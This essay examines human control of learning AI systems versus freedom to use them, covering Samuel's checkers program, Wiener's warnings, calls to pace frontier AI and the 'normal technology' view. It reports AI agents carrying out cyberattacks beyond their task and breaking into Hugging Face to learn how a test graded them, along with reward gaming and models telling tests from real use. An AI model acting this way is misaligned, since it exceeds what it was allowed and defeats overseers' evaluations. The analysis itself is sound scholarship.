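# Human Control of AI Systems That Learn, and the Freedom to Use Them

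## What human control means, and why learning makes it harder

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's power to direct, correct and stop an AI system in time to make a difference. The subject mostly concerns learning systems, which get their behaviour partly from data or experience and only partly from rules their makers wrote. Examples include chatbots, image generators and much of the software that steers robots. A learning system can act in ways its makers neither specified nor foresaw. People disagree about how to respond to this, partly because they mean different things by "control".

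The argument predates the present technology. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) recounts how American manufacturers went from seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 to 7,500 within ten years. He describes a debate in the following decade between optimists, who expected automation to free workers from drudgery, and critics, who feared that the logic of the machine would replace human need in dictating how people worked.

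### Control of the machine and control of the user

Control can mean that people control the machine, so that it does what they tell it to and they can halt it when it goes wrong. It can also mean that the state controls the people who use the machine, for example by requiring them to hold a licence, keep records or avoid certain uses. Establishing whether one kind of control exists does not establish whether the other does.

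Someone can consistently want AI systems to be under human control without wanting their users to be regulated, or the reverse. A person might run an AI model on a home computer that carries out every instruction and halts on command, without any official knowing it exists. The owner has full control of the model, and no one controls how the owner uses it. Someone who dislikes regulation may want this very much, since a tool its owner can't control is a poor tool. Conversely, a government could license every clinic that uses a system for allocating hospital beds, while the doctors inside have no way to overrule the system's allocations. Someone might choose this if they trusted the system's calculations more than the doctors' judgement and also worried about careless clinics.

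The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, also separates malicious use from loss of control. Malicious use includes criminals using a working system against a victim. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An obedient system offers no protection against malicious use and, if anything, helps the criminal, who needs it to follow instructions.

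A 2019 essay, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, makes a similar distinction. Engineers worry that a machine will escape its designer's control, whereas social critics ask who designs and controls a technology, who benefits from it and who loses out. The critics' concerns could remain even if the designer had complete control of the machine.

Lawmakers sometimes use state control over companies to help people keep control of machines. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, both of which address loss of control and place obligations on developers. Evidence is needed to show whether this approach works, because a law can bind every developer without making the machines any easier to stop.

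### Directing, understanding and stopping

To control a machine, people need to be able to direct it, understand it and stop it in time. Directing it means setting what it works towards and being able to change that later. Understanding it means having enough information to tell what it is doing and whether something is going wrong. Stopping it in time means having a working way to halt or correct it before harm happens.

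Researchers describe human control in slightly different ways, but the three accounts here all include more than an off switch. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) requires that people understand how a system reaches its decisions and have effective ways to intervene. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override AI systems. A companion report on AI agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility, legibility and human oversight among its ten principles.

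Having one part of control also doesn't guarantee having the others. Suppose a user tells a program to clear out a mailbox, and it pursues exactly that aim but finishes several hundred deletions before the user has looked at any of them. The user had only direction. A company that has let the public download its model may have only understanding. Its engineers can read reports of misuse, reproduce the method and know precisely how it works, but they can't redirect or switch off the copies running on other people's computers. A night guard with the key to a data centre's power supply can stop any system in the building without having set its goal or knowing whether it is doing well.

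Part of control can also exist only on paper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a person who approves a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately, and an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. A hospital is in the second position if its records, rotas and prescriptions all pass through one system.

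So human oversight, in which assigned people watch a system and may override it, is one of several ways to exercise control. The same paper argues that control can be effective without a person approving every action. Limits on what a system may access, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can provide some of the control, provided they still constrain the system when conditions change.

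*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical proposal. It argues, with some justification, that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. The paper defines it, without reference to machines, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. Similarly, people might command their machines and still fail to get what they want. They might also keep what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

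That may be what matters in the end, but it is different from control over the machine. A farmer can lose the harvest to hail even with every machine switched off. For disputes about power over the machine, the paper's more useful point is that control is relative, always belonging to somebody at some level. A company may control a chatbot that its customers cannot alter, while the customers still decide whether to use it. Asking whether people control a system therefore requires specifying which people.

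### A program that learned checkers

Learning weakens some parts of control more than others. In ordinary software, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and harms*, developers explicitly define all the logic behind the system's behaviour, which makes the system easier to control, predict and understand. Developers of AI systems often instead define an objective and constraints, select data, and apply an algorithm that produces the model.

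In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described an early program of this second type, which ran on an IBM 704 computer. It looked ahead several moves and scored the board positions it reached. Then it worked backwards through the tree of possible moves, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine, and played the move that came out best. The score was a weighted sum:

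score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

P is the piece advantage, which Samuel gave a fixed place in the formula. Each f is another feature of the board, such as mobility (roughly, freedom to move), scored as the machine's rating minus the opponent's. Each w is a weight, a number that determines how much the feature counts and in which direction. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38.

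Samuel supplied the list but left the weights to the program, which found them largely by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. At each of its moves, Alpha compared the score it had saved for its previous position with a new score it got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, so features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight and features that had counted against it needed less. If the new score was lower, the weights needed the opposite correction. Beta kept its weights for the whole game, then took over Alpha's formula if Alpha had won. Alpha received a black mark for each loss, and after three of these the program usually cut Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

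The following numbers are invented for illustration. Samuel's actual program used powers of 2 as weights and chose its moves by looking ahead. Suppose there are only two features, piece advantage and mobility, and two possible moves. The weight of piece advantage stays at 1.0, while play raises the weight of mobility from 0.1 to 0.5.

| | Piece advantage | Mobility | Score before learning | Score after learning |
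|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | +1 | −2 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Move B | 0 | +3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |

Before learning, the program plays A, which wins a piece. Afterwards it plays B, which keeps the board open. It switches when the weight of mobility, w, passes 0.2, the point where A's score, 1 − 2w, equals B's, 3w. Nobody typed 0.2 into the program. The programmer wrote the rule (add up the weighted features and play the move with the higher score), but the program learned the weight that makes it choose B from the games.

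The real program was far less tidy. In Samuel's first test series, of 28 games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Even someone who knew the code by heart could not have predicted how the program would play by the end without running the games. Fairly good amateurs who played it midway through the series called it "tricky but beatable", and by the last games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It also had gaps that nobody had planned, and after 28 games it still had not learned to win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. These gaps are important context for Samuel's claim that such a program can outplay its own programmer after eight or ten hours of machine play, as is his caution that the tests were too few to prove the procedure stable. His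 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much better scoring method, but the program using it still could not outplay checkers masters.

Samuel kept firm control over what the program learned to do. He fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term himself, and remarked that with the sign reversed the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers, and would get better and better at it. He could also stop a run and restore earlier settings by hand. But he lost some understanding of how the program played, because some of its features had little to do with ordinary checkers lore and he had found them more or less by accident. This mattered little to him, since only a game was at stake. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), nonetheless used programs of this kind as grounds for a general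 warning about learning machines, and Samuel rejected that warning.

### From sixteen weights to billions

Samuel mentioned another approach, a randomly connected network that would learn through reward and punishment. He thought it might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices were a long way off. Today's general-purpose models are closer to that idea than to his own program. They are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units where every connection has a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes.

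A large model has billions of weights, but the bigger difference from Samuel's program may be where its features come from. Samuel had to supply his list by hand because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. A modern network discovers its features during training, so a person who inspects it finds weights but no written rules or list of named features. The inner workings of these models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

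Training is also now mostly separate from use. Alpha revised its weights as it played, whereas developers now do most of the training before people use the model. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and further rounds reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. After that, the weights ordinarily stay the same until the developer issues an update. Developers can therefore test a fixed model before anyone relies on it, which helps with control, though less than one might hope. The same report warns that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

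Control also depends on what a system's output can do. Samuel's program showed its move on the console lights and waited for the opponent. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The user can state the goal in a sentence of plain English, so directing such a system is easier than ever, but people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm.

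Models also differ in how capable they are and in who can obtain them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its learned numbers, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Publication benefits researchers and businesses with few resources, but nobody can recall the published copies, and their safeguards are easier to remove. Giving users more control of the model in this way leaves the developer and the state with less control over what users do with it.

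There are three competing positions on what should follow. The first is that people must keep the power to stop and correct learning systems, and must answer for what those systems do. The second is that people should be free to own, run, change and apply AI without first getting permission (freedom of use), because AI is a tool. The third, which has far fewer supporters, is that people should transfer some of the decisions they now make to AI systems (handover).

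## The case for keeping learning machines under human control

The view that people must keep the power to stop and correct their machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, and signed it Cellarius. The letter applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler suggested that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, much as natural selection determines which animals and plants do. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best and let the others die out. He thought watches might one day replace clocks in this way.

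If machines develop like that, people can lose control of them without any machine rebelling. People improve the machines because it is profitable, and spend more and more of their lives tending them. Butler expected humans to become "the inferior race" in both power and self-control. He granted that the machines would be free of envy and greed and would treat people kindly, much as he thought people treated their horses and dogs, so humans would probably live better than before. He still called for war to the death and the destruction of every machine. He said that any objection that this was impossible only proved that human servitude had already begun.

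Butler probably didn't want anyone to smash the clocks, and his letter is at least half a joke. But its argument is odd. He grants that the machines would be better than people and that people would be comfortable under them, so he can object only to being ruled.

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the same theme in a 1951 radio talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that if thinking machines were possible, they would probably soon outstrip human beings, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should expect the machines to take control at some stage, he said, as in Butler's later novel *Erewhon*. In another talk that year, he considered keeping the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people should feel greatly humbled even if this worked. Turing's talks give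 only limited support to the case for human control, because he forecast that machines would take control but did not argue that anyone should prevent it, and he seems to have enjoyed the thought of machines deflating self-important intellectuals.

The engineering argument came from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, begins by rejecting the assumption that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People had inferred from this assumption that they could always interfere with a machine they had made. Wiener's counterexample was the learning checkers program, which could beat its programmer with tactics he hadn't foreseen. Wiener concluded that it had escaped the programmer's "completely effective control".

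That conclusion is only partly right, since Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves but could still halt it. Wiener's other arguments are better, because in them he explains how someone who can turn a machine off may still fail to do so in time.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener accepted that people will probably come to understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried about how long that would take. Even a machine no cleverer than its makers can work so fast that it finishes a task long before anyone understands how it did it. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before its driver can react. Any criticism of what the machine did then comes too late to matter. He concluded that, to avoid disaster, people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance.

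Engineers usually have to understand an improvement to ordinary machinery in order to make it, so their understanding mostly keeps up with the machine. A machine that learns can improve without anyone understanding how. Samuel's checkers program got better by playing against itself, and Samuel didn't need to learn anything for that to happen.

People also need to know that something is wrong. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles and motor nerves may work well but patients can't stand up because they can't reliably sense where their limbs are. Someone who has an off switch but no good information about the machine is in much the same position.

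His everyday example was a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even though he is free to switch the factory off and nothing in it is cleverer than he is.

Some invented figures make the point clearer. Suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day and sells 30,000, and each unsold bottle costs the owner 10 cents. He loses $2,000 a day, and his total loss depends on how long he takes to find out and to act:

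loss = loss per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

If he sees sales figures every week and can stop the line at once, he loses at most $14,000. If the figures take six months to reach him, he loses about $360,000, even though he can still stop the line at once. If a new production line loses money 25 times as fast, he can lose $350,000 before he sees the first weekly report. A faster off switch would save him almost nothing, so he needs to get the figures sooner or run the line more slowly.

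A manual control does help someone who knows what is going on. Hong retells how the astronaut John Glenn insisted on steering his spacecraft himself when its automatic control began to malfunction. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He had less faith in devices that fail safely, such as a pump that breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding, because engineers can design these only for dangers they have already recognised.

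A second machine could monitor the first, since it can react just as fast. But somebody would still have to tell the second machine what counts as going wrong, and Wiener thought people were bad at this.

### Winning by the wrong rules

Part of the trouble in the bottle factory is that it was told to maximize output, when its owner presumably wanted profit. Wiener thought that the same kind of mistake could destroy a country. He considered it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything its owners cared about, including national survival.

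Suppose the game awards a side 10 points for each enemy base it destroys. Plan A destroys six bases and loses no cities, so it scores 60. Plan B destroys eight bases but loses all 20 of the country's own cities. It scores 80, so the machine chooses it. The programmers notice this and subtract 2 points for each city lost, which lowers plan B's score to 40. The machine then chooses plan C, which scores 70 because it destroys seven bases and loses no cities, but which ruins the country's farmland. The programmers can subtract points for farmland too, but they have to think of it before the machine controls real missiles.

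Wiener later explained why this is harder than ordinary planning. People usually pursue a goal by comparing results along the way with what they expected and turning back if they don't like what they see, so they need only enough foresight for the next stretch. When the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, the designers have to foresee every step at the start. In a passage of the 1960 paper that AI researchers still quote, Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

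Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made badly specified objectives a central problem of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell traced it to the standard way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine makes the result worse. For example, social media software designed to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict.

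Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. The invented war game shows why this might work. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to people not minding ruined farmland and to their minding it as much as losing 100 points. Plan C is then worth 70 − 50 = 20 points on average, so the machine chooses plan A, which is worth 60. If it asks people first, half the time they would permit plan C, worth 70, and half the time they would rule it out, leaving plan A, worth 60, for an average of 65. As long as asking loses it fewer than 5 points, the machine has a reason to consult people, which it would not have if it were certain of its objective.

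Russell's version leaves much of the problem in place, because designers must still anticipate what people might care about. If they never allow for the possibility that farmland matters, the machine will not ask about it. People's behaviour is also poor evidence of what they want when they are tired or misled. Still, his version at least gives the machine a reason to accept correction, whereas Wiener could only advise people to state their purpose properly.

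### A servant both intelligent and subservient

Wiener's remaining argument compares machines with slaves. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but he also called it self-contradictory, because the owner wants the slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. He imagined that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes. He thought that as machines become more efficient and work at a higher psychological level, Butler's catastrophe of machine dominance comes nearer.

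This is the weakest of his arguments as it stands, because the Greek philosopher wanted his own life back, whereas a machine may have no aims that compete with its owner's. Intelligence alone would then give it no reason to rebel. But a smaller version of the conflict remains. A servant who understands the purpose of an order will sometimes see that carrying it out to the letter would defeat that purpose, and must then either disobey or let the intelligence go to waste. The master has a problem too, because a master who can't check the servant's reasoning ends up taking the servant's advice. Whether real AI systems resist correction has to be studied through experiments and through models such as the "off-switch game", which analyses when a machine would let people turn it off.

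Despite these concerns, Wiener wanted people and computers each to do what they were good at. For translation, he recommended a machine with an expert human translator as its critic and teacher.

### The calls to slow down

Near the end of his paper, Wiener turned from machines to science, which he described as a process far slower than an individual life. He warned against naively assuming that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. If understanding must keep pace with performance, people can try to understand faster or let performance improve more slowly. The recent campaigns are mostly about slowing down.

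The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the most drastic demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's publication on 22 October 2025, with signatories who agree on little else, including the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. More than 70,000 people have since signed. The prohibition would not cover ordinary AI tools, which the institute expects to help people flourish.

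The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for much less, but its signatories work at frontier AI companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees signed it, arguing that no single company or country can slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi endorses this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and points out that the letter prepares for future coordination without calling for a change of pace now.

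By September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was arguing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, gives his two reasons. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and in an incident that summer OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

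Amodei proposed three steps that stop short of halting training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

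That last claim is a judgement by someone with inside knowledge, and nobody has measured how much a year would help. Amodei also has commercial interests, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a similar assessment. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This standard is close to Wiener's requirement, and people who build the machines say they are failing to meet it.

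Slowing down also requires action from governments, which move slowly themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politics to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further than Amodei did. Common Dreams reports that they introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent systems and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

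### Superiority and self-government

Wiener's arguments explain how people lose control of machines, but not why people should have it. Writers give two reasons and often treat them as one. Russell, for instance, asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and their autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, but the two need separate defences.

The argument from superiority is that whoever judges best ought to rule, humans judge better than machines, and therefore humans ought to rule. The second premise is a factual claim, and it has been getting weaker for a long time. Hong describes how, as machines came to look intelligent in the 1960s, people looked for the essence of humanity in emotions and feelings instead. Wiener thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time, though he expected that level to keep rising. In 1963 his examples of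 what the brain could handle and computers couldn't were poems, novels and paintings, which chatbots and image generators now produce on request.

People may still judge better than machines in many fields. But if machines overtake them, the principle that the best judge should rule would no longer support human control and would instead be a reason to put machines in charge.

Someone might defend human control by saying that humans can suffer and machines can't. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to care about what happens to humans. But it doesn't show that humans judge well, since babies can also suffer and they have poor judgment.

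The other argument is that people are entitled to govern their own lives whether or not they are superior to machines. A patient may refuse an operation although the surgeon knows far more about it, and a country may want independence from an empire that runs its railways well. Neither has to show that it would make better decisions than the surgeon or the empire. Only this argument fits Butler's letter, where the machines are wiser than people and kind to them. It also fits a remark by Wiener, who wrote that any sensible man would consider human purposes paramount in the relations between people and machines. He made this remark separately from his list of what the human brain does better, so it didn't depend on the brain being superior. The superintelligence statement implies something similar, because its prohibition could be lifted only if the technology were proved controllable and the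 public also wanted it.

People still have this entitlement when machines become more capable, but it is a limited argument for human control. People who govern their own lives can choose to let a machine manage their savings or plan their journeys, so the entitlement is more about being able to take decisions back than about making every decision themselves. It is also weaker where one person's choice affects others. A pilot's right to govern his own life doesn't give him a right to fly 200 passengers by hand if the autopilot is safer. And if machine government would save a great many lives, someone who rejects it has to explain why self-government matters more than saving them. It may well matter more, but the entitlement alone doesn't settle how much loss of life it can justify.

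Wiener's practical arguments become stronger as machines improve. A more capable machine gives people less time to react and pursues a badly stated purpose more effectively. Good evidence that a machine understood human purposes would weaken the case for human control, but such evidence becomes harder to check as the machine's reasoning gets further beyond what people can follow.

### Which humans?

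Keeping a machine under human control doesn't settle which humans control it, and a machine that obeys them perfectly may leave everyone else worse off. Wiener saw this danger in people he called gadget worshipers, who are impatient with human limitations and delighted to find subordinates that never talk back. They may also want to shift responsibility for a terrible decision onto a device that nobody fully understands. As Hong recounts, the critic Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that authoritarian systems had always had a serious weakness, their dependence on people who sometimes disobeyed, and that automation had removed it.

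The same worry came up in the dispute of November 2026 over a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who saw the risk in "technofascists", not in the software. The worry has also followed the calls to slow down, with each side objecting to control in somebody else's hands. Amodei would give much of the work to companies and democratic governments, and he wanted to keep China from overtaking them in the meantime. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. President Trump also refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

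The argument from superiority gives no good reason to object when some humans use machines to rule others. If the best judge ought to rule, then the cleverest humans presumably ought to rule the rest, with or without machines. The argument from self-government does give a reason, because it holds that each person is entitled to a say over their own life. A dictator with an army of obedient robots has complete control of his machines and uses it to take that say away from his subjects. So anyone who wants human control for the sake of self-government also has to ask how the controllers are accountable to the people they affect. Russell's own proposal raised a version of this problem, since a machine designed to satisfy only its owner's preferences would have no reason to avoid harming anyone else.

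The objection doesn't show that control is unnecessary, though. If nobody can stop a system, voters and courts can't either. Control makes accountable government of the machine possible, but people still have to build the institutions to exercise that control.

The argument from self-government also supports an objection to some forms of control. If people are entitled to run their own lives, they can plausibly claim a say over which tools they use and for what. A government that licenses every model to keep machines under human control takes away some of that say.

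## The case for leaving people free to use AI as they choose

The case for freedom of use has two premises. One is that AI is a tool with no aims of its own, so everything it does is something a person does with it. The other is that people should be free to use their tools without asking permission, as long as they don't harm anyone else. If both are true, the government needs as good a reason to stop someone from running an AI model as it would to stop them from using a lathe or a printing press.

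Some people hold only one of these premises. Someone may regard AI as a tool, like a car, and want its users to be licensed as drivers are. Someone else may suspect that AI systems have aims of their own and still want people to be free to run them, just as people may keep dogs, which have wills of their own.

### A machine without a will

Wiener had used Samuel's checkers program as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. Samuel answered him in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his refutation. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It doesn't work by magic, it has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel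 thought this would hold even for a program that changed its own rules, because somebody would first have to tell it how to proceed.

The argument depends mostly on the idea of subsidiary intentions. Samuel wanted his checkers program to win. If it came to favour positions with plenty of freedom to move, it did so only because such positions had helped it win, so on his account that preference was an extension of his own wish to win.

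But "put in" can mean supplied or foreseen. Anyone who knows a little programming can write ten lines that find the millionth prime number without knowing what it is, even though the program determines the answer. In the same way, Samuel did not know in advance what weights his program would learn. So he was right that there was nothing magical in the program, and Wiener was right that it could surprise its programmer, though neither man seems to have thought the two claims were compatible.

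Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to defend. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions a boat-racing program that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. The circling followed from the programmers' rule about points, so Samuel would have to say they intended it. But they wanted the boat to finish, and the program did something else even though it had no will. Saying they intended the circling is like saying a parliament intends every loophole in its tax laws.

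Samuel ended by saying that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers do think that human choices have ordinary physical causes. If they are right, there is no magic in people either, so its absence from a machine doesn't show that the machine lacks a will.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of having developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. That was a reasonable verdict on the computers of 1981, which rarely pursued a goal unattended. In the same comments, Samuel quotes a more useful remark that Wiener made in 1952, before his warnings. Wiener wrote that the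 machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. So a person can agree with Samuel that machines have no will and still be afraid of them.

Today's models also make it harder to say whose intentions a machine carries out. A language model learns much of its behaviour from text that millions of people wrote and its engineers have mostly not read, so no particular person specified its output. The user is often the only one with a definite purpose in mind, so anyone updating Samuel's argument should probably look for the intention in the user as well as the programmer.

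### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool, but they argue from how people adopt new technology rather than from a theory of the will. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, not that it is unimportant. They reject the view of AI as a separate species, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

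Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that better AI methods take a long time to change the world. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they needed over two decades because each round had to be carried out safely on real roads. Electricity took nearly forty years to make factories more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly slow with AI, and to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with unimportant ones. Under this approach, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would never be given more important work.

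They therefore prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build or distribute it, banning open-weight models, or restricting fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Resilience means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, wherever it comes from.

In phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for a fraud or a sale. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest people, but granting them helps criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the defence to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They add that criminals can ignore a licensing law, and that if everyone depends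 on the same few models, one flaw can affect everyone. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

The argument works well for phishing because defenders get constant practice and most failures are small. It is less reassuring for an attack that happens once and kills thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, but they think screening orders for dangerous materials would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

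These arguments are compatible with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They want rules for high-stakes uses, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they point out that American meatpackers and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their analysis excludes military AI. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

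In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. This is a large concession, because they had expected early tests to expose bad behaviour before it mattered, and here the damage happened during a test. They still think their belief in gradual change has held up, because the agents were discovered while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

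Their latest statement came in November, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation. They now set out their view in four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed of human and organisational change limits how fast it transforms society, more than progress in capabilities does.
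- Existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.
- Managing the risks takes many kinds of defence, and resilience, the most neglected, must become central.

They expect capable models to remain widely available, which helps explain why they have so little faith in restricting access. They also criticise people who protect existing professions for their own sake, for example by banning AI legal advice.

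Not all of Kapoor and Narayanan's critics favour restriction. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like past technologies. That seems correct, since a technology can start slowly and later behave unlike any before it. But the essay argues that their policy conclusions may still be right because slowing down would weaken the West's defences while its adversaries improved their attacks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them about jobs but thinks the risks, some of them unknown even to developers, justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may sell.

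### The liberty premise

Even if AI is a tool, the claim that people should be free to use it needs its own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in passing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a licensing law based on fear of superintelligence would do this.

The classic argument is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. If a man follows a chatbot's bad advice about his diet or lets it choose his shares, he may end up ill or poor. His friends may argue with him, but on Mill's view the state may not stop him. Mill thought that people generally know their own circumstances better than officials do. He also thought that societies discover good ways of living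 by letting people try different ones. This reason applies particularly well to a new technology, because nobody knows its best uses yet.

Mill treated trade differently because selling something to the public affects other people. He thought society had the right to regulate trade, and he defended free trade mainly because it gave better results. A company that sells access to a chatbot therefore can't simply use the same argument as a person who runs one at home.

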